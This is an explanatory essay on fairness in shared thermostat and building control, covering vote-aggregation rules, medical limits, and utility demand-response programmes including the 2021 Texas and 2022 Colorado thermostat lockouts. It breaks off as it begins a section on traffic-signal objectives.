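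If the others exaggerate too, the mean depends on the limits of the slider in the app. With a slider from 10 to 30 °C, Anna and Bruno report 10, the other three report 30, and the mean is 22. With a slider from 20 to 30, Anna, Bruno and Clara report 20, Edith reports 30, and David can get his preferred 23 by reporting 25. Raising the slider's lower limit therefore warms the office by one degree, which whoever chose the limit probably didn't intend.

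The median stays at 22.5 °C throughout. Edith was already above it, so reporting 30 doesn't change it. She can move the median only by reporting less than 22.5, which would make the room colder. Anna, who is below the median, can move it only by reporting more than 22.5, which would make the room warmer.

This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite temperature and likes the room less the further it is from that favourite, in either direction. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied rules for such preferences that use only the reported favourites, treat everyone alike, and never choose a temperature when another would suit some people better and nobody worse. He proved that nobody can gain by lying under such a rule if and only if it always chooses the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers, which economists call phantom votes.

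With five people, there are therefore four phantoms. Placing two at the bottom of the scale and two at the top gives the ordinary median. The mean, the worst-off rule and the trimmed mean cannot be written in this form. The trimmed mean ignored Edith's 30, but David can still gain by misreporting. If he reports 24.5 instead of 23, the three middle numbers average exactly 23, his favourite temperature.

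An operator can also use phantoms to include a public goal without giving anyone a reason to lie. Suppose the operator wants to save heat in winter and moves two of the four phantoms to 21 °C, leaving one at each end of the scale. The nine numbers in order are then the bottom of the scale, 20.5, 21, 21, 22, 22.5, 23, 26 and the top, so the setpoint is 22 °C, half a degree cooler than before.

Moulin's proof does not cover people whose preferences have two peaks. Someone might be happy at 20 °C in a jumper or at 25 °C in a shirt, but dislike everything in between because neither outfit suits it. The proof also assumes a single decision, while an office's occupants have to choose a temperature every day.

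### Losing every day

The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far a report is from the middle. For the same reason, it doesn't account for how far Edith's true preference is from the middle, and no formula that uses only her report can distinguish a true extreme preference from an exaggerated one.

The choice between the median and the mean matters most to a permanent minority. Suppose three people always prefer 21 °C and two always prefer 25 °C. The median is 21 °C every day, which is 4 °C too cold for the two, and it would still be 21 °C if they preferred 28 °C. The mean is 22.6 °C, which is 1.6 °C too warm for the three and 2.4 °C too cold for the two.

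The group can also take turns. Three days at 21 °C and two at 25 °C give the same average distances as the mean, 1.6 and 2.4 °C. But if everyone tolerates one degree, the mean leaves all five uncomfortable all week, while turns give the majority three comfortable days and the minority two. If a 4 °C error stops people from working and a 2 °C error is only a nuisance, the mean may be better. *FAIRO* (2023) compares these two approaches with learned controllers in a simulation of three rooms that share one setpoint for 62.5 days.

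Taking turns works best when people's needs change at different times. *FaiR-IoT* (2021) simulated three residents whose activities varied. At a fixed 70 °F (21 °C) or a fixed 76 °F (24 °C), their predicted comfort votes went outside the range from −1 to +1. A learned controller kept all three within it, mostly by switching between those same two setpoints at the right times. Designers usually aim for a narrower range, however, of −0.5 to +0.5.

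### Keeping an account of past losses

In *Exploring fairness in participatory thermal comfort control in smart buildings*, Shin, Yus and colleagues (2017) present the first study of fairness in systems that let occupants vote on temperature. They note that the usual rules for combining votes (majority, mean, trimmed mean and median) can each be unfair to some participants. They adapted a definition of fairness from scheduling, the branch of computing that deals with how jobs share a machine, designed a way of combining votes to satisfy it, and compared this method with the usual rules in simulated scenarios. Fairness in scheduling is judged over many turns, so applying the idea to a room means judging the temperatures set over time rather than today's temperature alone.

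Suppose such a rule is used in a room shared by five people, three of whom prefer 21 °C and two 25 °C. Each person starts with a weight of 1, and each day gains 1 for every degree between the room's temperature and their preferred one. The controller picks the weighted median, the temperature with at most half of the total weight on either side. On Monday it picks 21 °C, because the three outweigh the two by 3 to 2. The two then gain 4 each, so on Tuesday they outweigh the three by 10 to 3 and the room is set to 25 °C. The temperature continues to alternate, so by Friday the two have had their preferred temperature on two days out of five, in proportion to their share of the group, without anyone programming a rota.

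*Diversity and Sustainability Trade-offs in Group Thermal Comfort Provision* (Ma, 2023) compared five strategies in simulated office buildings in five cities: following the majority, letting the setpoint drift towards the outdoor temperature, favouring people who had lost out in earlier decisions, a hybrid of those three, and a constant 23 °C. Majority rule did best on individual comfort. The loss-based rule and the hybrid did best on equality, and drift and the hybrid used the least energy.

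The hybrid also had the best overall score, but that score is an average of the three rescaled measures. An office that cares more about comfort than equality could rank the strategies differently based on the same results.

Ma measures equality by how widely people's accumulated extra losses are spread. A measure of spread needs to be paired with a measure of comfort, because people can be equally miserable. Jain's index, which computer scientists proposed in 1984 for sharing computing resources, shows this problem. The index is (Σx)²/(n·Σx²), which equals 1 when everyone has the same x. If x is each person's distance from their favourite temperature, the index for Anna's office is 0.50 at the median of 22.5 °C and 0.99 at 40 °C.

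How long the account should run is another choice. *FinA* (2023) tested a controller that scores each person's recent discomfort as

u = (1/100) · Σ (j/100) · vⱼ, for j from 0 to 99

where vⱼ is the distance between the temperature a person wanted and the one they got. The controller takes a reading every six minutes, so 100 readings cover ten hours. In the simulated house, with three people over about twelve days, that is long enough to make up for a cold morning in the evening. A worker who is cold only during Monday meetings would start every Monday with a clean record.

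Keeping accounts also brings back the incentive to exaggerate. If Edith reports 30 °C instead of 26, the ledger records four extra degrees of discomfort each day she loses, so she wins more often later. Taking the median removes this incentive in a single vote, but not when today's report affects tomorrow's weight. A system can reduce the problem by making people give something up for what they request. In "karma" schemes, participants spend non-monetary credits to get priority and earn them by giving way.

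*Sustainable Heating with Karma* (2026) simulated such a scheme for apartments at the KTH Live-In Lab in Stockholm. The units share a heat supply, but each has its own temperature. The occupant of Unit 4 keeps opening the windows. When the controller divided the heat in proportion to demand, everyone became less comfortable. Under the karma scheme, Unit 4 became much less comfortable than the others, which were hardly affected.

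This seems fair if the occupant of Unit 4 is careless, but less fair if the windows are open because the kitchen has no extractor fan or because someone has asthma. The credit balance records how much heat was used but not why.

Fairness between individuals can also hide differences between groups. *OccuReward* (2026) used a language model to rewrite the reward of a simulated building controller. In the first rounds, elderly women were consistently the least satisfied of the simulated occupants. By the third round, their satisfaction had risen by 567% and that of health-sensitive people by 54%, while energy costs had fallen by 3.2%. A 567% rise multiplies a score by about 6.7, so if the score cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 15% or less. Much of the improvement therefore reflects how poorly the first controller served elderly women.

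### TREATI, and how much its fairness term can do

Von Frankenberg und Ludwigsdorff's thesis presents TREATI, a framework that first detects a conflict, then compares several ways of settling it and picks the one with the highest score. It looks for conflict by calculating the entropy of the votes:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of voters who gave answer v, such as "warmer", "no change" or "cooler". The entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when two answers get half the votes each. TREATI needs at least 0.4 to act. One dissenter among 12 voters gives 0.41, which is just enough, but one among 13 gives 0.39. One more vote with the majority could therefore stop TREATI from acting.

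TREATI then compares ten strategies. Some change the temperature according to the average vote, one uses Fanger's formula, and one leaves everything alone. Others suggest "task actions" to individuals, such as putting on a sweater, switching on a desk fan or having a hot drink, or combine these with a new temperature. Each strategy gets an acceptability score:

γ = 0.6·S + 0.2·η + 0.1·F + 0.1·E

S is occupant satisfaction, η is energy saving, F is fairness and E concerns the effort the strategy demands, all rescaled to run from 0 to 100%. The fairness term is

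F = [ (number satisfied) − Σ (1 − hᵢ) ] / (number of votes)

The sum covers the people the decision overrules, and hᵢ is person i's average satisfaction over the last ten decisions. Overruling someone who has often lost therefore lowers the score more than overruling someone who has usually won.

The effect is smaller than it looks. Suppose nine people want the room cooler and three want it warmer. The three have lost all of the last ten decisions, and the nine have lost only one. The fairness term F is (9 − 3)/12, or 50%, if the system sides with the nine, and (3 − 0.9)/12, or 17.5%, if it sides with the three. Choosing the option with the higher F therefore means overruling the three for an eleventh time.

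More generally, let the minority be a share m of the voters. If the minority has always lost and the majority has always won, siding with the majority scores 1 − 2m and siding with the minority scores m. Even then, siding with the minority scores higher only when m is greater than a third.

The weight of 0.1 shrinks the effect further. In the same room, F differs by 25 percentage points between three people who have always won and three who have always lost, which changes acceptability by 2.5 points. By the thesis's estimate, raising a cooling setpoint by 1 °C saves 10% of energy, which adds 3.3 points. TREATI helps a small minority mostly through task actions, which can give the three people heaters while the other nine have their cooler room.

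Von Frankenberg und Ludwigsdorff tested TREATI on twelve simulated people in a 140 m² office, because COVID-19 restrictions ruled out an occupied building. TREATI produced higher satisfaction, greater fairness and lower energy demand than either Fanger's formula or a fixed setpoint. But the simulation generated past decisions at random, to represent uncertainty, so the simulated occupants had no real history of losing. The fairness result is therefore not evidence that TREATI makes up for earlier losses.

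Satisfaction was also calculated, mainly from how closely the decision matched each vote. It averaged 100% in 100 check runs with identical votes. In another 100 runs with mixed preferences, the situation the tool is meant for, it averaged 75%, below the 80% that comfort standards aim for.

### Trials with real people

Few researchers have tried any of this on people who share a room for long. Neubauer and colleagues call the Yokohama office trial, in which GPT-4 set the temperatures, the strongest comfort result from a real building in the research on language models. The trial is less informative about fairness because its discomfort score averaged the feedback from different areas, and an average can improve while the same person stays cold throughout.

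*Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) reports a January 2025 experiment that was better suited to the question. Four people sat in different parts of one room for three winter days, under four control scenarios, while the researchers estimated the temperature at each seat. All four reported how warm they felt and how satisfied they were. But they were two men and two women in their twenties, all of normal weight because the researchers didn't want body mass to affect the votes. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out many of the people most likely to be uncomfortable at a shared setpoint.

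People at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology can scan a code on their desk and vote "Too Cold", "Perfect" or "Too Warm", according to HKUST's *Making UST feel Just Right with an AI-Powered Thermal Management System*. A machine-learning system combines the votes with sensor readings. People can't exaggerate how many degrees warmer or cooler they want the room, because the vote doesn't ask for a number, but they can still vote more often than their colleagues.

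*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026), a multidisciplinary review, calls for long field studies to capture conflict between people who live together. A three-day trial is too short for a permanent minority to form or for people to learn to game a rule. Longer trials should also report each person's losses, not just the average.

### What a campus has to share besides degrees

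All of these rules assume that the equipment can deliver the chosen temperature. A qualitative study of AI plans for a large university campus, summarised in OwnYourAI's *AI and Sustainable Building Automation Systems (BAS)*, questions that assumption. The study gathered the views of energy professionals, AI researchers and student representatives. Its central argument is that fairness depends on how an institution distributes resources and makes decisions, not only on the algorithm.

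Students, energy professionals and AI researchers meant different things by fairness. Students wanted to be physically comfortable in class and to have an equal chance to prepare for the conditions, for instance by knowing how to dress. Energy professionals wanted responsibilities that their staff could realistically meet, and worried that AI would add to operators' work. AI researchers were concerned about comfort models that fit the majority and build its preferences into the automation.

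Old buildings are the clearest difficulty because many of them lack modern sensors and controls, so a new system would work best where rooms are already most comfortable. If a room's only sensor is by the door, a median computed for the room applies only to the area near the door. *The colours of comfort* (Gauthier et al., 2020) suggests that complaints in open-plan offices often come from local conditions, such as direct sunlight or poorly adjusted equipment. For example, Edith might ask for 26 °C because she sits beside a cold window. The rules above would treat her request as a difference in preference, even though a draught strip could fix the problem.

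The study also describes an AI system that suggested dimming the lights in a parking garage to save energy. The parking staff refused because people would feel unsafe in the dark. Politics within the institution corrected the AI's suggestion in this case, but in others it may protect a bad arrangement, such as senior staff controlling the thermostat. A junior employee may then gain a lot from a rule that gives everyone's preference equal weight.

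The campus study affects whether to repair rooms or change the rule first. If a third of the rooms on a campus can't hold any setpoint, repairing them will probably do more for fairness than replacing the mean with the median in the others. The choice of rule still matters, because even with perfect equipment somebody has to choose between 22.5 and 23.25 °C. A rule that produces individual suggestions and explanations also needs staff to answer the people who disagree with them.

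### Medical need

Many people with multiple sclerosis have worse symptoms when their bodies warm up, and cold can cut off blood flow to the fingers of people with Raynaud's. Colleagues should not be able to outvote such needs, just as they cannot vote to turn off the ventilation.

Suppose Anna has multiple sclerosis and can work safely only up to 23 °C. The median of 22.5 °C happens to be within her limit, but the worst-off rule gives 23.25 °C, or 25.25 °C after Edith reports 30 °C. The specification should therefore make 23 °C a hard upper limit whenever Anna is in the room. The controller then uses the median of the others' votes, or 23 °C if that median is higher. If Edith has Raynaud's and needs at least 24 °C, no shared setpoint is acceptable, and a manager has to find one of them a different room or a reliable source of warmth or cooling at the desk.

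*EMMA* (Davison, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype at Ball State University in Indiana that gives priority to medical conditions. If two people in a room make conflicting requests and one has a condition, the system accommodates that person and tells the other why it could not grant their request. The researchers hypothesize that outcomes become fairer when people hear about one another's needs.

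The explanation may help, but it can also reveal private information. In an office of five, "a colleague has a medical need for cooler air" identifies Anna within a day or two. EMMA also stores medical conditions, along with age, gender and ethnicity, when users volunteer them. A controller needs only a limit, such as "no more than 23 °C at desk 4 on weekdays", which an occupational health adviser could confirm without telling the building's operator the reason. Confirmation by someone outside the room also helps guard against exaggeration, since people have the strongest incentive to exaggerate a limit that overrides every vote.

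### Making the disagreement smaller

A fan or a heated chair shifts one person's preferred room temperature. Suppose each device shifts it by 2 °C. Anna, with a desk fan, now prefers 22.5 °C, and Edith, with a heated chair, prefers 24 °C. The five preferred temperatures become 22, 22.5, 22.5, 23 and 24 °C. The worst-off rule sets the room to 23 °C, and nobody is more than 1 °C from their preference, compared with 2.75 °C before. Edith also gains much less by exaggerating.

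The Californian research institute CIEE (2026) is studying how to connect such devices to building automation systems from any manufacturer. It lists open offices with conflicting preferences and reception desks near busy doors among the likely uses. Therese Peffer, who manages the project, expects the real energy savings to come from that connection. If the building's software can detect that the fans are running, it can let the office get a little warmer in summer before it starts the chiller.

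Zoning gives people separate setpoints. If Edith had her own zone, the other four could have 21.75 °C, which is within 1.25 °C of each person's favourite. This needs walls, or at least separate air supplies, because an open-plan office cannot hold 21.75 and 26 °C side by side. Moving desks is cheaper where a room already has a warm end and a cool end. But a manager has to ask people where they want to sit, because Hirsch and colleagues found no support for predicting people's preferences from their comfort type.

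These solutions still distribute work unequally, because the person who puts on a sweater, fetches a hot drink or changes desks is usually the one who lost the vote. TREATI gives each action an effort value, 0.5 for changing clothes and 0.75 for a drink, but it adds the values up for the whole group, so six people who each put on a sweater once count the same as one person who does it six times. An operator who relies on personal devices should at least pay for them and keep the shared setpoint within the range those devices can compensate for. If a heated chair makes up for 2 °C and the operator then lowers the room by 3 °C, Edith ends up colder than before.

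## When a utility or owner may override the occupant

Edith prefers 26 °C, but the operator has authority over the temperature, which is the right to make the choice that the system carries out when people want different things. A landlord in another city may have authority over a flat's thermostat without caring how the flat feels. Authority also differs from technical power, since a utility that can change a thermostat over the internet may not have the right to.

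The philosopher John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room and enjoys talking with a friend there. He is happy to stay, but he isn't free, because the lock would stop him if he tried to leave. A professor of real estate, writing in The Conversation, compares the occupants of smart buildings to this man, since a building can satisfy their preferences while taking away their say.

In large buildings, staff usually have the final say. Messe Frankfurt's *When Buildings Learn, and Humans Decide* (2026) describes five sites, including Schiphol airport and a hospital in Abu Dhabi, where staff can overrule the digital systems. It has no data on what passengers or patients could change. In a home, the person at the thermostat normally decides, so a utility must obtain some of that authority before changing the setting.

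### How a utility gets to change a thermostat

A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. When supply runs short, a utility can start another power station, cut off districts in turn (rolling blackouts), or use prices or payments to get customers to change how much electricity they use and when (demand response). *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a brief for Colorado's legislature, cites an estimate that demand response could meet about 6.5% of peak demand in organised US wholesale markets.

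A thermostat programme begins with enrolment. EnergyHub's *Program Terms and Conditions* cover a 2026 programme in Texas in which the company adjusts thermostats on behalf of utilities and the grid operator. Applicants must be at least 18, have a compatible, internet-connected thermostat, and accept the terms online. Participants get a chance to win $5,000 each season, while EnergyHub receives roughly $12 to $40 per kilowatt. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, pays its participants directly, with a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year.

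On a hot day, the utility schedules an event. During Xcel Energy's 2020 season, thermostats first pre-cooled each house for two hours, then raised the setpoint by 4 °F (2.2 °C) for four or six hours between 2 and 8 p.m., according to an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse attached to Xcel's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). After the setpoint rises, the air conditioner stays off until the house warms to the new setpoint, then runs less than it otherwise would, so the largest savings come early in the event.

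An occupant who gets too warm during a demand-response event can normally override it by turning the thermostat back down. When the event ends, the thermostat returns to its usual setting and the air conditioner runs harder to cool the building again. Some of the electricity use has therefore only moved to another hour, but this still helps a grid that is short of power at five o'clock. In San Antonio in 2021, about 150,000 enrolled thermostats could cut demand by 128 megawatts, or 0.85 kilowatts each, according to figures in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs* (Mulder, 2021).

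South Dakota's regulator asked why a customer who can opt out should get any reward. Xcel Energy replied that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the option, or remove them from the programme.

### Texas, June 2021

During a hot week in June 2021, while the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was asking people to save electricity, some Houston-area residents found their homes warmer than they had set them. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) gives the companies' explanation. The utility CenterPoint Energy had called a test event, one of two a year, from 2 to 5 p.m. on 16 June. EnergyHub adjusted the enrolled thermostats under the Smart Savers Texas programme, which allowed increases of up to 4 °F. Neither company's statement gives the number of homes affected.

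Customers could override the event, but some didn't know it was happening. Brandon English came home to find that his wife and three-month-old daughter had woken up sweating at 78 °F (25.6 °C), according to Gizmodo's *Texas Power Companies Are Remotely Raising Temperatures on Residents' Smart Thermostats*. His family's thermostat had come with a home security package. Another resident, Karen Rogers, found the cause in an activity log.

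The television host Tucker Carlson said that power companies had done this without people's permission. Mulder, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim false because customers join through an online form that shows them the terms, and EnergyHub then emails them to confirm. Chuck DeVore, a critic of the programmes whom Mulder interviewed, agreed that customers give permission but objected that few read the small print. The rating doesn't contradict that objection.

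EnergyHub's 2026 terms still let people override any event, but they allow events at more times. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram described Smart Savers as having two to eight events a summer, on weekdays between 1 and 7 p.m. The 2026 programme also runs in winter and at weekends, can adjust thermostats at any hour in an emergency, and has no limit on the number of events, though EnergyHub expects up to eight a season.

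The Public Utility Commission of Texas' rule *Goal for Average Total Residential Load Reduction* now governs programmes run by electricity retailers. These programmes must not adversely affect the needs of critical-care customers or those with chronic conditions, and enrolment ends when the customer changes retailer. The rule does not appear to cover EnergyHub's programme, because that programme gets its funding through utilities and ERCOT.

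### Colorado, August 2022

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures above 90 °F (32 °C), the 750 MW Comanche 3 coal unit in Pueblo failed. Xcel raised the setpoints of thermostats in its AC Rewards programme without warning and disabled the override. CPR News (2022) reports that Xcel had used the programme 35 times in six years and had always let households override before. A company vice president said there had been no time to give notice. That explains the lack of warning, but not why Xcel disabled the override, since leaving it on takes no time.

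9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports 22,190 participants in Colorado, or 1.5% of Xcel's customers there. This figure counts everyone enrolled, including people who were out or would have left the thermostat alone, so the number who tried to override Xcel's control and couldn't is probably much smaller.

Tony Talarico told reporters that the thermostat in his partner's home was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Others reported indoor temperatures of up to 88 °F (31 °C) on social media. A setpoint of 79 °F doesn't explain temperatures that high, but those homes' air conditioners may have been too weak for the weather, or the households may have started from much higher setpoints to save money.

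Xcel's website told customers they could opt out at any time, except in rare system emergencies. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. The terms Xcel filed for its Minnesota programme in 2019 were more precise. The *AC Rewards Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers* allow "Mandatory Events", which nobody can override, only after a formal Level 2 alert. Such an alert means a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. News reports on the Colorado lockout quote Xcel's phrase "energy emergency" without naming an alert level.

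A week later, a customer told Denver7 that Xcel had locked his thermostat although he had never enrolled. Xcel's Emmett Romine said more events were possible that summer and the company was looking for ways to improve communication. In April, four months before the lockout, Xcel had responded to Guidehouse's evaluation by promising better communication about events. In November, Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) counted over 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of the year and did not mention the lockout. Most of those months came before the lockout, so the figure can't show whether it discouraged people from enrolling.

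When hot weather and a plant outage coincided again in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked customers to set their thermostats to 78 °F or higher from 3 to 10 p.m., about where Talarico's had been stuck. Participants can now "opt out of any event, any time", according to the enrolment page that EnergyHub hosts for Xcel. If the binding terms also allow this, Xcel has given up the lockout. A utility can keep some emergency powers without a lockout. Under EnergyHub's terms for a programme in Kentucky, the utility may start an emergency event without notice, but the occupant can still override it.

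### How often people override, and who gets hot

*Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 report by the consultancy Navigant that up to 30% of households override during events. It also cites later studies in which discomfort was a leading cause of these overrides.

Guidehouse surveyed random samples of Xcel's Colorado participants after three events in the summer of 2020 and received 201 responses. On average, 20% of respondents said they had opted out, compared with 44% of those who knew about the event. If nobody opted out without knowing about the event, fewer than half of the respondents knew about it. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that people accept the heat. But warning everyone wouldn't necessarily raise the rate to 44%, because some people learned of the event only when their home became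 warmer, and they had more reason to override.

Guidehouse also sent a placebo survey on a day without an event. Nearly half of the 83 respondents reported a change in comfort anyway, so people blame events for some discomfort that has other causes. About 90% of customers said they were likely to stay in the programme.

Thermostat logs would give better data than people's memories. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) uses logs from Ecobee thermostats to study a voluntary request to turn heating down. It counts a household as complying if its setting is 65 °F (18 °C) or lower. The researchers also checked whether people turned the furnace off, changed the thermostat's mode or stopped triggering its motion sensor, and found no large responses of these kinds. A similar study of locked and unlocked cooling events could measure how much a lockout adds.

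There is less evidence on who bears the heat. Guidehouse described lower-income homeowners and renters as under-represented and recommended interviewing them. Xcel's Minnesota programme accepted only single-family homes with central air conditioning, so many poorer households could not join. Those that do join may end up with hotter homes than other participants, because an event adds the same number of degrees to every setpoint, including one a family has already raised to save money. People at home in the afternoon, such as infants and retired people, are also exposed to more of the heat than those who are out at work.

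### Does enrolment make a lockout legitimate?

Romine defended the lockout by pointing out that customers had chosen to join a voluntary programme and that Xcel paid them for it. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The customer understood the terms and accepted them freely.
2. The terms allowed the utility to block overrides in an emergency.
3. The customer was entitled to agree for everyone in the home.
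4. The agreement still held on the day of the event.
5. The utility kept to the terms.

If all five are true, the lockout was legitimate, even for people who were hot and wanted it to stop. This argument has some force, because a grid operator can't rely much on a promise that people can drop as soon as it becomes unpleasant, and adults often accept money for a commitment they may later regret.

The premise that customers understand what they agreed to is doubtful. Guidehouse surveyed 54 newly enrolled customers and found that most did not know about pre-cooling and some were unsure whether they had enrolled. A one-line exception on a website may be enough for a contract, but it is weak evidence that a customer knew about the exception and accepted it. The customer's answer to a separate question at enrolment, such as "May we block your override in a declared emergency, for up to two hours?",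 would be much better evidence.

If a landlord enrols the thermostat in a rented flat, the landlord collects the $100 but the tenant has to live with the hotter rooms. EnergyHub's Texas terms require the applicant's age and a working device, but not the consent of the people living there. Xcel's only advance notice in 2020 came through the thermostat's app, which in this case would be on the landlord's phone. The tenant can still turn the thermostat down during an ordinary event, but loses that control in a lockout because of an agreement the landlord made.

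The operator should ask the occupant to confirm the enrolment, pay the occupant the reward, and ask again when a new tenant moves in. The landlord can object that they own the thermostat and that the tenant could have asked about it before signing the lease. Owning the device might justify choosing its model, but the heat affects the person in the room. The Texas retail rule partly protects new tenants, since enrolment lapses when they open an account with another retailer, but it doesn't help if the account stays in the landlord's name.

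A different problem arises when a resident falls ill after enrolling. Suppose a healthy woman enrols in May and in August starts taking a heart medicine that makes heat dangerous for her. Her consent in May was informed and free, but she agreed to an uncomfortable afternoon, not the risk of a trip to hospital. She could leave the programme, but few people will think of their thermostat contract just after a diagnosis, and leaving could cost her money. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019) states that customers who left within 12 months would lose their $75 joining credit. In Minnesota, households that had accepted a free thermostat and left within two years could also have to pay for the device and its installation.

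### When every override raises the risk of a blackout

The best case for a lockout holds even if the occupant never consented to it. In a severe shortage, each override adds demand, and if the shortage gets bad enough, the utility has to cut off whole districts. People there would lose their air conditioning altogether, as well as their lights and perhaps their medical equipment, though most of them never enrolled in a program or received a payment. Since a utility may impose rolling blackouts without anyone's consent, it seems strange to forbid a much milder measure that could prevent them.

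How much a lockout helps depends on how many people would otherwise override. If each thermostat in Colorado saved the 0.85 kilowatts that San Antonio's did, Xcel's 22,190 participants would save about 19 MW, or 2.5% of Comanche 3's capacity. If 20% of them overrode, the savings would fall to about 15 MW. The lockout would then have prevented a blackout only if the shortage left after every other measure was between 15 and 19 MW, because the remaining participants would have covered a smaller shortage and even full participation would not have covered a larger one. If 44% overrode, the range would widen to between 11 and 19 MW. These estimates are rough because houses and weather differ between the two states, but they suggest that the lockout was unlikely to have prevented a blackout.

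The calculation could change as programmes grow. Brattle's *An Assessment of ERCOTs Proposed Residential Demand Response Program* (2026) includes cases in which residential demand response in Texas, from thermostats, home batteries and car chargers, grows by 900 or 3,000 MW by 2030. If customers overrode a fifth of the 3,000 MW, the grid would lose 600 MW of demand reduction, almost as much as Comanche 3 can generate.

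Even then, preventing harm to others can't be the whole justification, because it would also allow Xcel to lock the thermostats of people who never enrolled. Participants should put up with the heat first because they agreed to it and were paid, and the utility might hold them to that agreement on a particular afternoon because of the risk of a blackout. A lockout needs both the paid agreement and the blackout risk, as well as limits on how much harm it can do.

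One such limit is a medical exemption. Xcel already has a medical certification programme for power cuts. Denver7 (2026) reports that customers with medical needs can get advance notice of shutoffs and up to $10,000 towards a backup battery, and CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out* (2026) describes the same rebate as help during planned wildfire outages. A utility could also use its medical register to exclude people from lockouts. The register would still miss the woman with the new heart medicine, so the thermostat also needs a release button that restores cooling at once without requiring proof. Some people would press it just because they were warm. The utility could withhold that day's payment from everyone who presses it, and an ill person would lose very little money.

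A temperature ceiling protects people who aren't on any register. Guidehouse suggested that Xcel consider a temperature threshold for its events. With a ceiling of 82 °F (28 °C), a family that normally keeps its house at 80 °F would get an increase of two degrees instead of four. The ceiling can't cool a house whose air conditioner is already running constantly, so the utility should leave such homes out of events.

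Guidehouse also advised keeping events to four hours or less where possible, and suggested calling on only some of the participants at a time. These limits reduce how much demand the utility can cut at once. If a shortage lasts six hours and each home takes part for four, on average only two-thirds of the homes can be participating at any moment.

### A priority order for one hot afternoon

These limits can be combined into a ranking, like the one for the overheated classroom. The example below uses four flats and invented numbers. Setting a real health limit would require medical advice.

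1. Life safety: anyone who presses the release button gets full cooling.
2. Health limits: no setpoint may go above 28 °C, or above 25 °C for residents on the medical register, and no lockout may last longer than two hours.
3. Grid emergency: after a formal alert, the utility may raise setpoints by 2 °C and block overrides.
4. Occupant override: otherwise, the person in the flat decides.
5. Cost: if nobody objects, the controller saves money.

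Ana, Ben and Dev normally keep their flats at 24 °C. Chloe keeps hers at 27 °C because of the bill. Dev is on the medical register.

| Time | What happens | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The controller pre-cools the flats by 2 °C while power is cheap | Cost | All four cool down |
| 14:30 | Ben feels cold and asks for 24 °C | Occupant override | Ben gets 24 °C |
| 17:00 | A power station fails, and the grid operator issues a formal alert | Grid emergency | Ana's and Ben's setpoints rise to 26 °C, and overrides stop working |
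| 17:00 | The same increase would take Chloe to 29 °C and Dev to 26 °C | Health limits | Chloe's setpoint stops at 28 °C and Dev's at 25 °C |
| 17:20 | Ben asks for 24 °C again | Grid emergency | Ben stays at 26 °C |
| 18:15 | Ana feels faint and presses the release button | Life safety | Ana gets full cooling, and the manager phones her |
| 19:00 | The alert continues, but two hours have passed | Health limits | Overrides work again |

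Ben has the strongest complaint, because he lost his override for a measure that may have made no difference to the grid. He could reasonably prefer a scheme that let him give up money to leave. For example, the utility could keep the override switched on and offer everyone $20 to stay in the event. That would respect his authority, but the people who stayed for the money would probably be the poorer ones.

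Residents could also dispute who gets to declare an emergency. Outsiders can check a formal alert from a grid authority, but under EnergyHub's Texas terms, the company and its partners decide what counts as a system emergency. People there can still override. A utility that could both declare an emergency and block overrides would have a reason to declare one whenever power became expensive.

The hardest choice is to rank health limits above the grid emergency. At seven o'clock, the controller gives Ben back his override even if the extra demand helps cause a blackout that leaves thousands of people in flats hotter than his. A utility might therefore want to rank preventing blackouts at the top, as life safety, but it could then use the same reasoning in every shortage, and Chloe's 28 °C limit would protect her only when there was no shortage. It is safer to keep the health limits fixed and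 require a utility that wants an exception to show beforehand, from its own override records, how many megawatts the lockout would add.

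## Whose time a traffic signal counts

Drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians cannot opt out of the signal timings a city department chooses, whereas a household can decline to join a thermostat programme. The city usually states a general goal, such as keeping traffic moving or cutting emissions. An engineer must then turn this into a quantity that software can calculate every few seconds, and anyone left out of that quantity has no effect on the lights.

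### Phases, detectors and objectives

A phase is a set of movements that can safely have a green light together, and a cycle is one full round of phases. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) models three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne, each with four phases. On each road, one phase serves traffic going straight on or turning left, and another serves right turns, which cut across oncoming traffic. Pedestrians get their walk light at the same time as the traffic running parallel to them. Every green lasts at least 10 seconds, followed by 3 seconds of amber and 2 seconds of red in all directions.

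Traffic signal software sets how long each phase lasts and sometimes which phase comes next. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that two adaptive systems from the 1970s and 1980s, SCOOT and SCATS, together run more than 60,000 junctions. Wire loops under the road measure how much of each green light the traffic used, and the systems give more green time to the approach that used the largest share. The loops detect vehicles but not how many people are in them.

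Engineers mostly choose among five objectives. Queue length is the number of vehicles waiting. Vehicle delay is the extra time a vehicle takes compared with driving through without obstruction. Person delay multiplies that time by the number of people on board, and can include people on foot. Emissions objectives penalise stops, because accelerating again burns fuel. *Green Wave as an Integral Part for the Optimization of Traffic Efficiency* (2025) cites an estimate that red-light stops raise carbon dioxide emissions at signalised junctions by 11.5%. Engineers usually treat safety as a set of hard limits, such as two seconds of red in all directions.

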